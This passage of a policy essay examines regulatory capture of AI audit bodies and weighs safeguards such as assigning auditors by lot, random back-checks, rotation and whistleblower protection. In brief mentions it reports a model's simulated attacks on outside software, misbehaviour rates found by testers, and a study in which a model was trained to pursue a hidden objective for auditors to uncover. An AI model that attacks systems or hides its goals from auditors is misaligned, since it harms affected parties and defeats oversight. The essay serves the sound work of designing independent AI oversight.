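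Many of those experts learned the work at the companies. Paul Christiano, whom the American institute chose in 2024 to lead its AI safety work, had run a research team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, who joined the British institute to lead its research, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Khan thinks such moves are almost unavoidable, but she criticises OpenAI's blueprint for encouraging temporary service in government without mentioning any rules on conflicts of interest. Owning shares in a former employer may influence a tester as much as having friends there, because the tester has money at stake in the result. But a tester who left over safety disagreements may be harder on the company than a stranger would be.

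There is little evidence that testers have become lenient, and some of their published findings suggest they haven't. The British institute reported GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks on outside software projects, and Apollo Research would not treat the low rates of misbehaviour it found as reassuring. Both had relied on OpenAI's cooperation, and OpenAI included both findings in its own report on the model. But dependence would most likely influence the work by discouraging testers from proposing tests the company might object to, and outsiders can't count tests that were never proposed.

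Overseers' dependence on developers is therefore well documented, but capture is not. A law that compelled access would stop developers from shutting testers out. It would do less about the shortage of qualified people, because examiners would still come from the same small profession as the developers' own staff.

### The White House and the American testing centre

On 8 November 2026 AP reported that officials at CAISI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The claim came from two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, so the president already has authority over it. Informal reporting would make the use of that authority harder to see, because it might leave no record of who asked for what.

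CAISI is in a poor position to resist such a request. A director hired in April 2026 lost the job within days, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute has since been acting director alongside his other work. Other staff have left too. By August members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems were performing. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre.

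Some critics fear that the administration will alter or mute the centre's findings to benefit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money, which it needs. The centre's silence may also have more ordinary causes. It is losing staff and has a part-time head, so it may finish fewer reports, and the June executive order put some testing of hacking ability into a classified process.

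AP's reporting is evidence that the centre is exposed to political control, but it doesn't show that anyone changed a finding. If a White House official suppressed a report because he believed bad news would hurt American industry, that would be political control, and it would become capture if a developer had arranged it. Outsiders couldn't distinguish either case from an ordinary staff shortage, because all they would see is that no report appeared. If the centre published regularly and gave reasons for anything it withheld, outsiders would at least know when to start asking questions.

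The administration also banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February and suspended the company's two newest models in June. One would expect a captured government to favour the industry, though it might favour some firms over others. Officials who can help or hurt particular companies also have leverage over them, and a company that fears the White House has good reason to flatter it. Whether officials are favouring companies or pressuring them, a clean audit from their government would be worth less to everybody, including the company that received it.

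### The Commerce Department and Megaspeed

The case that looks most like capture concerns chip exports rather than an AI audit. The Commerce Department enforces American restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, is a major customer of the chipmaker Nvidia. According to a New York Times account that Lau and colleagues summarise, Commerce agents spent months investigating whether Megaspeed was smuggling chips, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The department then handed the case to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

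The public interest is unusually clear here, because Congress has made enforcing the export laws a public duty. It is less clear whether the department moved away from it. Giving the case to the Justice Department might have been a way to get rid of it, but the Justice Department prosecutes crimes, so the referral might equally have been an escalation. The only evidence that Nvidia caused the handover is the sequence of events. Company lawyers often speak to investigators about customers, and the Times account, as summarised, does not establish what Nvidia's lawyers said or why the department acted.

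Later events have added suspicion without settling the question. Lawmakers criticised Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, for not acting against Megaspeed sooner. House Democrats began investigating an unproven allegation that Nvidia holdings associated with his family had influenced his decisions. On 23 November 2026 the department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its list of firms subject to export restrictions. The listing weakens any claim that Nvidia's customer was permanently protected, but it came after several weeks of damaging publicity.

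In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration also granted the company's request to sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Critics say the chips strengthen a military rival, while defenders of such sales argue that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Without agreement on which policy would have served the public interest, the case is better evidence of Nvidia's access to power than of capture.

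Both cases matter for AI auditing because the FRONTIER Act and the AEGIS Act would put the most important decisions in the same department. Bullock wrote in July that Lutnick has generally been sceptical about AI safety, so the department might not make a new audit scheme a priority. If Lutnick sincerely holds these views, they are no more evidence of capture than a safety campaigner's would be. The department's mission is a more lasting problem. The department promotes American business and exports but also restricts some exports, and the next secretary will inherit both jobs. The offshore drilling agency had a similar conflict.

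Investigators could still find out what happened with Megaspeed. They would need Nvidia's messages to the agents, the document that sent the case to the Justice Department, and the agents' testimony on whether they wanted to give up the case. Democrats will be able to subpoena all of this once they control the House and Senate committees in January 2027.

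## Safeguards against capture and what each costs

Subpoenas may eventually show why the Commerce Department handed over the Megaspeed case, but by then the decision will be more than a year old. Congress can try to prevent similar doubts about an audit body when it designs one. Reformers have proposed about a dozen safeguards, each aimed at a particular cause of leniency. For example, a ban on joining a developer is meant to keep examiners from going easy on a company they hope will hire them, while a bigger staff is meant to help examiners who have too much to read. Most safeguards also reduce something harder to replace than money, such as expertise, speed or secrecy.

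### Who picks and pays the auditor

An auditor has a reason to please a developer that can drop it. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let developers choose and pay their auditors and verifiers. It forbids making the yearly auditor's pay depend on the result but has no such clause for verifiers, whose conflicts of interest the under secretary would regulate later. Verifiers would at least have to send each report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time.

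The usual remedy is for the state to assign the auditor and pay it from a common fund. ARI proposes passing every fee through a fund run by the regulator and capping the share of a verifier's revenue that comes from any one developer. Once enough verifiers existed, each developer would choose one for each area of risk and the government would assign another. The best evidence for assignment comes from Gujarat, where audit firms reported more truthfully at factories assigned to them than at factories that had hired them. But the assigned audits also came with better pay and back-checks.

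A revenue cap is hard to meet with so few clients. A verifier with no other business needs at least four developers as clients to earn no more than 25 per cent of its revenue from any one of them. If six developers each hired one verifier for all their verification, only one verifier could meet the cap. ARI's plan eases this by accrediting verifiers separately in five areas, such as offensive hacking and loss of control. Six developers would then have 30 assignments to give out, which is enough for up to seven verifiers with four clients each. But the country may not have seven teams good enough to do the work.

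The state should choose accredited auditors by lottery. An official who chose them could pick a lenient firm for a friend of the White House and a hostile one for a critic. A lottery will sometimes send a developer an auditor that doesn't know its systems, and it is also hard to get through Congress. In 2010 the Senate voted to have a board assign credit-rating agencies instead of letting the companies that issue bonds choose them. The final law only ordered a study, and the SEC never set up the system.

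Trahan's November revision has no bill text yet, so the July wording is still the only version Congress could vote on. The under secretary might try to require the assignment of verifiers by regulation, but under the July bill the developer "shall retain" its verifier, and Bullock warns that courts have grown sceptical of agencies that find broad powers in general wording. Congress would do better to settle in the statute how verifiers are chosen.

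### The arithmetic of back-checks

Assignment removes a reason for auditors to lie, and back-checks add the risk of getting caught. Back-checks have also worked outside Gujarat. In a trial on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia, Benjamin Olken (2007) found that raising the chance of a government audit from 4 per cent to 100 per cent cut missing spending by 8 percentage points.

Suppose an auditor gains $2 million from a false pass, perhaps because the developer renews its contract. If somebody proves that the pass was false, the auditor loses its licence and its other clients, which costs it $20 million. Call the gain G, the loss L and the chance of being caught p. Lying stops paying when:

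p × L > G, or p > G / L

Here the cut-off is 2/20, or 10 per cent. With a 5 per cent chance of being caught, the auditor would expect to lose only $1 million, so it would still profit.

An auditor's chance of being caught filing a false report is the share of audits that the state repeats, multiplied by the chance that the second audit proves the first one false. In Gujarat, engineers repeated 20 per cent of readings, and a second reading from an instrument in a chimney usually shows whether the first was false. Repeating a recorded hacking test is almost as conclusive. In an adequacy assessment, however, a second assessor who thinks the safeguards are too weak may simply have a different opinion. The percentages in the table are invented.

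| Finding | Share repeated | Chance that a repeat proves a false pass | Chance of being caught | Expected loss | Does lying pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result of a hacking test | 20% | 90% | 18% | $3.6 million | No |
| Judgement about safeguards | 20% | 30% | 6% | $1.2 million | Yes |
| Judgement about safeguards, with more repeats | 40% | 30% | 12% | $2.4 million | No |
| Judgement that experts can hardly ever settle | 100% | 8% | 8% | $1.6 million | Yes |

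If repeating an assessment proves a false pass only 30 per cent of the time, the state has to either repeat more than a third of assessments or keep repeating the original 20 per cent and raise the auditor's loss above $33 million. If it proves one only 8 per cent of the time, the threat of losing $20 million won't deter an auditor from lying, even if the state repeats every assessment.

Officials could stop asking for proof and punish any auditor whenever a back-check disagrees with its assessment, but that would hurt honest auditors too. Suppose a second assessor disagrees with 45 per cent of false passes and 15 per cent of honest ones. If the state repeats 40 per cent of assessments, a lying auditor has an 18 per cent chance of punishment and an honest one has a 6 per cent chance. Lying raises the risk by 12 percentage points, adding $2.4 million in expected penalties, which is enough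 to make it unprofitable. But an honest auditor also expects to lose $1.2 million each time it passes a model, so it will raise its fees, leave the business or refuse to pass any model on which colleagues might differ. ARI's version is more sensible, because a marked difference between two assessments would lead to a review, and a verifier would risk its accreditation only if it had acted in bad faith.

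Better records would settle more of these disputes. The FRONTIER Act would require developers and verifiers to keep each report and its supporting material for at least five years, so a second team could retrace the first team's work. The audit body could also test auditors on a model with a planted flaw, since officials would know what the auditors ought to find. In 2025, Anthropic researchers ran a similar test by training a model to pursue a hidden objective and asking four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not. However, planting flaws takes time and computing power, and auditors may guess which model has been altered.

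The bill allows back-checks but doesn't require them. The under secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate a finding, but the bill sets no minimum share of assessments to repeat and doesn't call for random selection or a different verifier. An under secretary who didn't want to find errors could choose never to order a repeat assessment. The choice of assessments to repeat would also have to stay secret, as KPMG's use of leaked inspection lists showed.

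The penalties may be too small as well. The bill sets fines for developers but none for verifiers. It also shields licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe, unless a victim can show by clear and convincing evidence that wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. A verifier's main risk is therefore losing its licence. If the licence brings $2 million a year in profit for five years, the verifier has $10 million to lose, and the chance of being caught would have to exceed 20 per cent to deter it.

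Without the immunity, a small firm might not apply for a licence, because it could hardly buy insurance against a $1 billion disaster. ARI would accept limited immunity while government examiners were doing the same work as the verifiers, and would reduce it once the public depended mainly on the verifiers.

### Rotation, cooling-off periods and pay

Rotation is meant to prevent friendships and a shared outlook from softening an examiner's judgement, but it has worked poorly on its own. Gujarat already made factories change auditors after three years, yet auditors still falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as passes. In Italy, where listed companies have long had to change audit firms after nine years, Mara Cameran and colleagues (2015) found that accounts were of lower quality in the first three years after a change than in later years.

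AI examiners would lose expertise in the same way. If an examiner needs six months to learn how a developer keeps its test records and which engineers to ask, he spends a quarter of a two-year posting learning, but only a tenth of a five-year one. The longer posting also leaves more time for capture, which a supervisor at the New York Fed thought set in within three weeks. A reasonable compromise is to replace one member of a four-person team each year, so that everyone stays for four years and each newcomer has a colleague with three years' experience.

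Cooling-off periods are meant to stop officials from favouring companies they hope to work for. Senior federal bank examiners, for instance, must wait a year before working for a bank they oversaw. Such rules affect behaviour. Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao found in *Closing the Revolving Door* that some federal officials kept their salaries just below the level at which a cooling-off rule would apply to them. But the evidence is mixed on whether the hope of a job makes officials lenient. Patent examiners favoured their future employers, while SEC lawyers who later left had mostly pursued cases more aggressively. A long ban could therefore also remove a reason for officials to be strict.

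Barring examiners from joining a developer after they leave would make hiring harder. An examiner on $250,000 a year might be able to earn $1 million at a developer or $400,000 elsewhere, so a two-year ban would cost him $1.2 million. To make up for that over a four-year stay, the audit body would have to pay him an extra $300,000 a year, which would more than double his salary. A one-year ban would halve the cost.

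Congress could also narrow the ban to developers that the examiner had recently reviewed. But an examiner who has rotated through all six developers in four years has reviewed every likely employer, so the narrow ban becomes a general one. The audit body could avoid this by also rotating people between hacking, biology and policy work, although few of them will be good at all three.

Higher pay helps an audit body recruit people and keep them long enough to become good at the work, but it is a weak defence against corruption. Jeremy Foltz and Kweku Opoku-Agyemang found that police officers in Ghana took more money from lorry drivers after the government doubled police salaries in 2010. In Gujarat, higher fees for auditors came with back-checks of their work. Pay for AI examiners should likewise depend on how accurate their findings are, at least where somebody can check them.

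### Levies and yearly budgets

An agency that needs new funding each year can lose it after upsetting a company with allies in Congress. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, but Congress would still have had to vote each year to provide the money. A levy on developers would be a steadier source. If the covered companies together spent $200 billion a year on AI development, a levy of 0.05 per cent of that spending would raise $100 million.

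However, levies make an agency depend on the companies it regulates. The Office of Thrift Supervision relied on fees from the banks it supervised, and Washington Mutual supplied 12 to 15 per cent of its revenue. Drug companies have paid fees to the FDA since 1992 in return for faster reviews, and the agency negotiates the review targets with the industry every five years. Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a review deadline had more safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed the data.

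The law should set the levy by formula, and no developer should be able to choose its regulator or bargain over deadlines in return for payment. The FRONTIER Act is much more limited, with fees that would cover only the cost of registering large developers. Congress would have to find the money for licensing and supervising verifiers.

Expiry dates have a similar effect to yearly budgets. Most of the June draft's main provisions would have lapsed after three years. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that liked much of the draft, worried that this would leave the system vulnerable to politics. A developer that dislikes its auditor can wait out three years more easily than ARI's nine. But an expiry date also gives Congress an easy way to get rid of an agency that the industry has captured.

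### What outsiders can see

In Laffont and Tirole's model, an agency favours the industry by hiding proof. Publication makes that harder, because a rival or an academic may notice that a test is missing. Publication also affects the companies. Matthew Johnson (2020) studied press releases from the US workplace safety regulator and estimated that one release about a violator improved compliance nearby as much as 210 inspections would have. This is good evidence that publicity changes how companies behave, but weaker evidence of its effect on examiners.

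Under the FRONTIER Act, one official, the under secretary, would control most of what outsiders learn. If a state attorney general thought a developer had cut too much from a verifier's report, the under secretary would settle the dispute within 30 days. The bill expressly gives the uncut report only to the under secretary and the US attorney general, so a state might have to dispute a cut without having read what was removed. From 2028 the under secretary would also send Congress an annual summary of serious incidents, with the companies' names removed. Because there are so few large developers, the summary will either make the companies identifiable or be too vague to use.

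Some secrecy is necessary, because a full account of how a model broke into a browser would help criminals do the same. The audit body could still publish, for example, that a model completed 14 of 20 hacking tasks without naming the tasks, and release more once software makers had fixed the flaws. Secure testing can also help expose capture. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), the administration's voluntary framework involves secure environments that log access in detail. A cleared reviewer could check such logs to see whether an examiner had left a successful attack out of a report.

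Whistleblowers can reveal what official files don't record. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that employees exposed 41 per cent of frauds in health care, where people can earn a reward for reporting false claims on the government, and 14 per cent in other industries. Rewards may also attract false accusations. Cato preferred the June draft's narrow protections because, under broader ones, an underperforming employee could make an accusation to avoid dismissal.

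Those protections were probably too narrow. They covered only people who reported a violation of federal law, and Bullock points out that state law already protects them in California, where most of the relevant employees live. An engineer who reported a dangerous but legal training run would have had no federal protection. A separate AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect people who report substantial and specific dangers to the public. It went to a House committee in May 2025, but by late November 2026 the committee had still not held a markup, the session at which it amends and votes on a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026).

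The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public report serious incidents in confidence, but the under secretary would have to review only developers' reports and could ignore the public's. None of the nine sections in the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office protects employees from retaliation. Anthropic's draft would protect whistleblowers, according to Baker Botts. Any such law should also protect people who work for the audit body and the verifiers. It should let them go directly to Congress, because an examiner whose report was softened might otherwise have to complain to the person who softened it.

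The GAO's yearly review is meant to catch slower changes. It would count licensed verifiers, look for barriers to new ones, assess how independent the verifiers are and recommend changes. It would cost little, but the section requiring it gives the GAO no right to see verifiers' private files. Congress should add that right. The most useful information would be how often each verifier passes models, how often back-checks contradict its findings, and where its staff go when they leave.

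A public advocate would deal with the problem Wagner described, in which outsiders drop out because they can't afford to read the file. Many American states pay an office to represent consumers when an electricity company asks to raise its prices. Stephen Littlechild, a former British electricity regulator, found that settlements with Florida's advocate accounted for most of the value of the state's electricity rate reductions over several decades. In an AI audit, the advocate could read the developer's 20,000 pages, commission a rival analysis and challenge a favourable finding before it became final.

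Twenty staff for the advocate at $300,000 each would cost $6 million a year, and the advocate's challenges would lengthen each review. One more office would also hold dangerous information. Electricity customers share an interest in low prices, but the public wants models to be both safe and useful, so Congress would have to tell the advocate which interest to represent. Safety is the better choice because developers already pay people to argue for release.

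### Several overseers or one national rule

All these safeguards protect a single agency. Another approach is to assume that the agency may fail and have other organisations check the same companies. Outside checks exposed Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. European regulators passed its diesel engines for years, until researchers at West Virginia University tested its cars on the road and found far more pollution than in the laboratory. California's air regulator and the federal Environmental Protection Agency investigated, and in September 2015 the company admitted that its software recognised official tests and cut emissions only during them. Similarly, China and the European Union grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019 before the FAA did.

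In principle, extra overseers make it much less likely that a dangerous model will be missed. If each of three overseers has a 30 per cent chance of missing it, and they work independently, all three will miss it only 2.7 per cent of the time. But if they all rely on the same federal test, they will miss the same models and the figure stays at 30 per cent. Extra overseers also raise more false alarms. If each independently has a 10 per cent chance of objecting to a harmless model, at least one of the three will object 27 per cent of the time, which is enough to block the model if the developer needs approval from all of them.

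The states have some advantages as overseers. A developer would have to win over many governments, and the president can't dismiss an elected state attorney general. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won that office in five states in November: Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. More states may therefore soon be willing to sue a company that the administration has spared, though they may also be more willing to sue for political reasons.

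Under the FRONTIER Act, a federal suit would take priority over suits by state attorneys general. If the US attorney general sued first, the states could not sue over the same violations. If a state sued first and the federal government sued later, the court would suspend the state's case, which could resume only if the court dismissed the federal case without a binding decision on the merits. An administration that wanted to protect a developer could therefore block the states by bringing a weak case and losing it. Congress could fix this by letting the states continue their own suits and having the court deduct any federal fine from the state fines.

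The strongest objection to relying on the states is that they lack capacity. Bullock argues that Illinois "on its best day" has a small fraction of Washington's ability to administer complex national rules, and he wants Congress to start building federal expertise now. Bank supervision gives another reason for caution. State examiners were more lenient than federal ones, and Countrywide moved to a regulator it preferred. Overlapping regulators help only if each can act alone and the company can't choose between them.

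Businesses have a reasonable case for one national rule. If all fifty states audited the same model, they would waste scarce experts' time, and each audit would create another copy of sensitive records. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that states and foreign governments disagree on key definitions and on which developers to cover. Cato adds that companies often follow one strict state's law nationwide, so a California law can end up applying to people who can't vote for California's legislators.

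Federal law overrides state law where Congress says so, and the wording of the preemption clause determines how much state law survives. For example, it would determine whether New York could keep a hypothetical 2027 law under which the state assigned an auditor to each developer.

| Proposal | Fate of the New York law |
|---|---|
| June 2026 draft | Probably falls for three years, if a court decides that it "specifically" regulates development |
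| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Falls, because it creates a new duty on outside auditing |
| Trahan's November revision | Stands if it is more protective than federal law |
| ARI's blueprint | Stands unless the federal audit covers the same conduct and protects the public at least as well |

A federal ceiling, which bars stricter state laws, gives companies certainty but leaves the public unprotected if the federal agency becomes lax. A floor lets states set stricter rules, but a court may need years to decide whose law is more protective. For example, New York might have the more independent auditor while the federal verifier had better access to records. The June wording would also have caused disputes. Bullock expected judges to consider a law's effect as well as its label, as the Supreme Court did in 2012 when it struck down a California ban on selling certain pig meat because the ban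 in effect regulated slaughterhouses.

Lawmakers are moving towards a federal floor, which states could exceed. Ted Lieu accepts that federal law can displace state law but would reject federal standards that act as a ceiling. Divided government is a practical reason to agree with him. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that it makes the scope and timing of any federal law uncertain. If Congress struggles to pass a law, it will also struggle to update it, and a ceiling would stop the states from filling the gap. Congress could still avoid most duplication by making states accept a federal audit wherever it met their own standard. It could also keep state laws in force until the federal system had rules, money and enough verifiers, and restore them if that system stopped publishing reports.

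Foreign regulators are the hardest overseers for American companies and presidents to control. A developer that left an embarrassing test out of its filings to US regulators would have to consider what it had told EU regulators. But the EU has its own lobbyists and interests, and American officials would not freely share with it classified tests of whether models can help make bioweapons. A developer can also keep a model out of Europe, which leaves the European Commission with little power over it. It would be most useful for trusted governments to repeat one another's unclassified tests and publish any disagreements.

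### Independence from companies and from the president

Several of these safeguards reduce the industry's influence by giving more power to officials, which is risky when the president can dismiss the person in charge. A common fund stops a developer from rewarding its auditor, but officials could withhold money from a verifier that criticised a favoured company. Cato thought that licensing verifiers invited capture, but it also valued private verifiers as a defence against a government that invented safety concerns to block a company it disliked.

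Security clearances pose the same problem, because the executive branch can revoke them. In 2025 President Trump moved to take clearances away from lawyers at several firms that had represented his opponents. A verifier or public advocate could lose access in the same way.

Steady funding doesn't guarantee independence either. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, without a yearly vote in Congress, and the Supreme Court upheld that arrangement in 2024. In February 2025 its acting director, whom the president had chosen, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau would not take its next payment.

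The best defence against both dangers is to leave officials fewer choices. The law can have a lottery assign auditors, a formula set their budget and a random draw select the cases for back-checks. It can also require officials to publish a reason whenever they overrule an examiner. These rules make the system clumsy, because officials can't send the best hacking team to the most worrying model. The audit body could direct a few extra audits as it sees fit, provided it couldn't cancel the random ones.

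The table sets out each safeguard with its evidence and its price.

| Safeguard | Mechanism it works against | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment by lot, paid from a common fund | Auditors pleasing clients who can drop them | Strong in Gujarat, but only as part of a package | Poorer matches between auditors and developers |
| Random back-checks | Hidden or invented results | Strong for measurements, weak for judgements | Repeated work, and risk for honest auditors |
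| Rotation | Friendship and a shared outlook | Weak when used alone | Lost expertise |
| Cooling-off periods | Hope of a job at a developer | Mixed | Fewer recruits, or much higher salaries |
| Higher pay | Staff shortages and departures | Useful with checks, poor against corruption alone | Money |
| Levy fixed by formula | Budget cuts after an unwelcome finding | Mixed, because fees can create dependence | Less control by Congress |
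| Publication with limited redaction | Hidden findings | Good for companies' behaviour, thin for examiners' | Information that could help attackers |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Evidence that never reaches a file | Good in corporate fraud, especially with rewards | False accusations and leaks |
| Yearly GAO review | Slow loss of independence | Little direct evidence | Small, but the GAO can't give orders |
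| Funded public advocate | Too much paperwork for outsiders | Encouraging in electricity pricing | Delay, and another holder of secrets |
| State and foreign overseers | Failure of a single agency | Good individual cases, but state bank examiners were softer | Conflicting rules and more false alarms |
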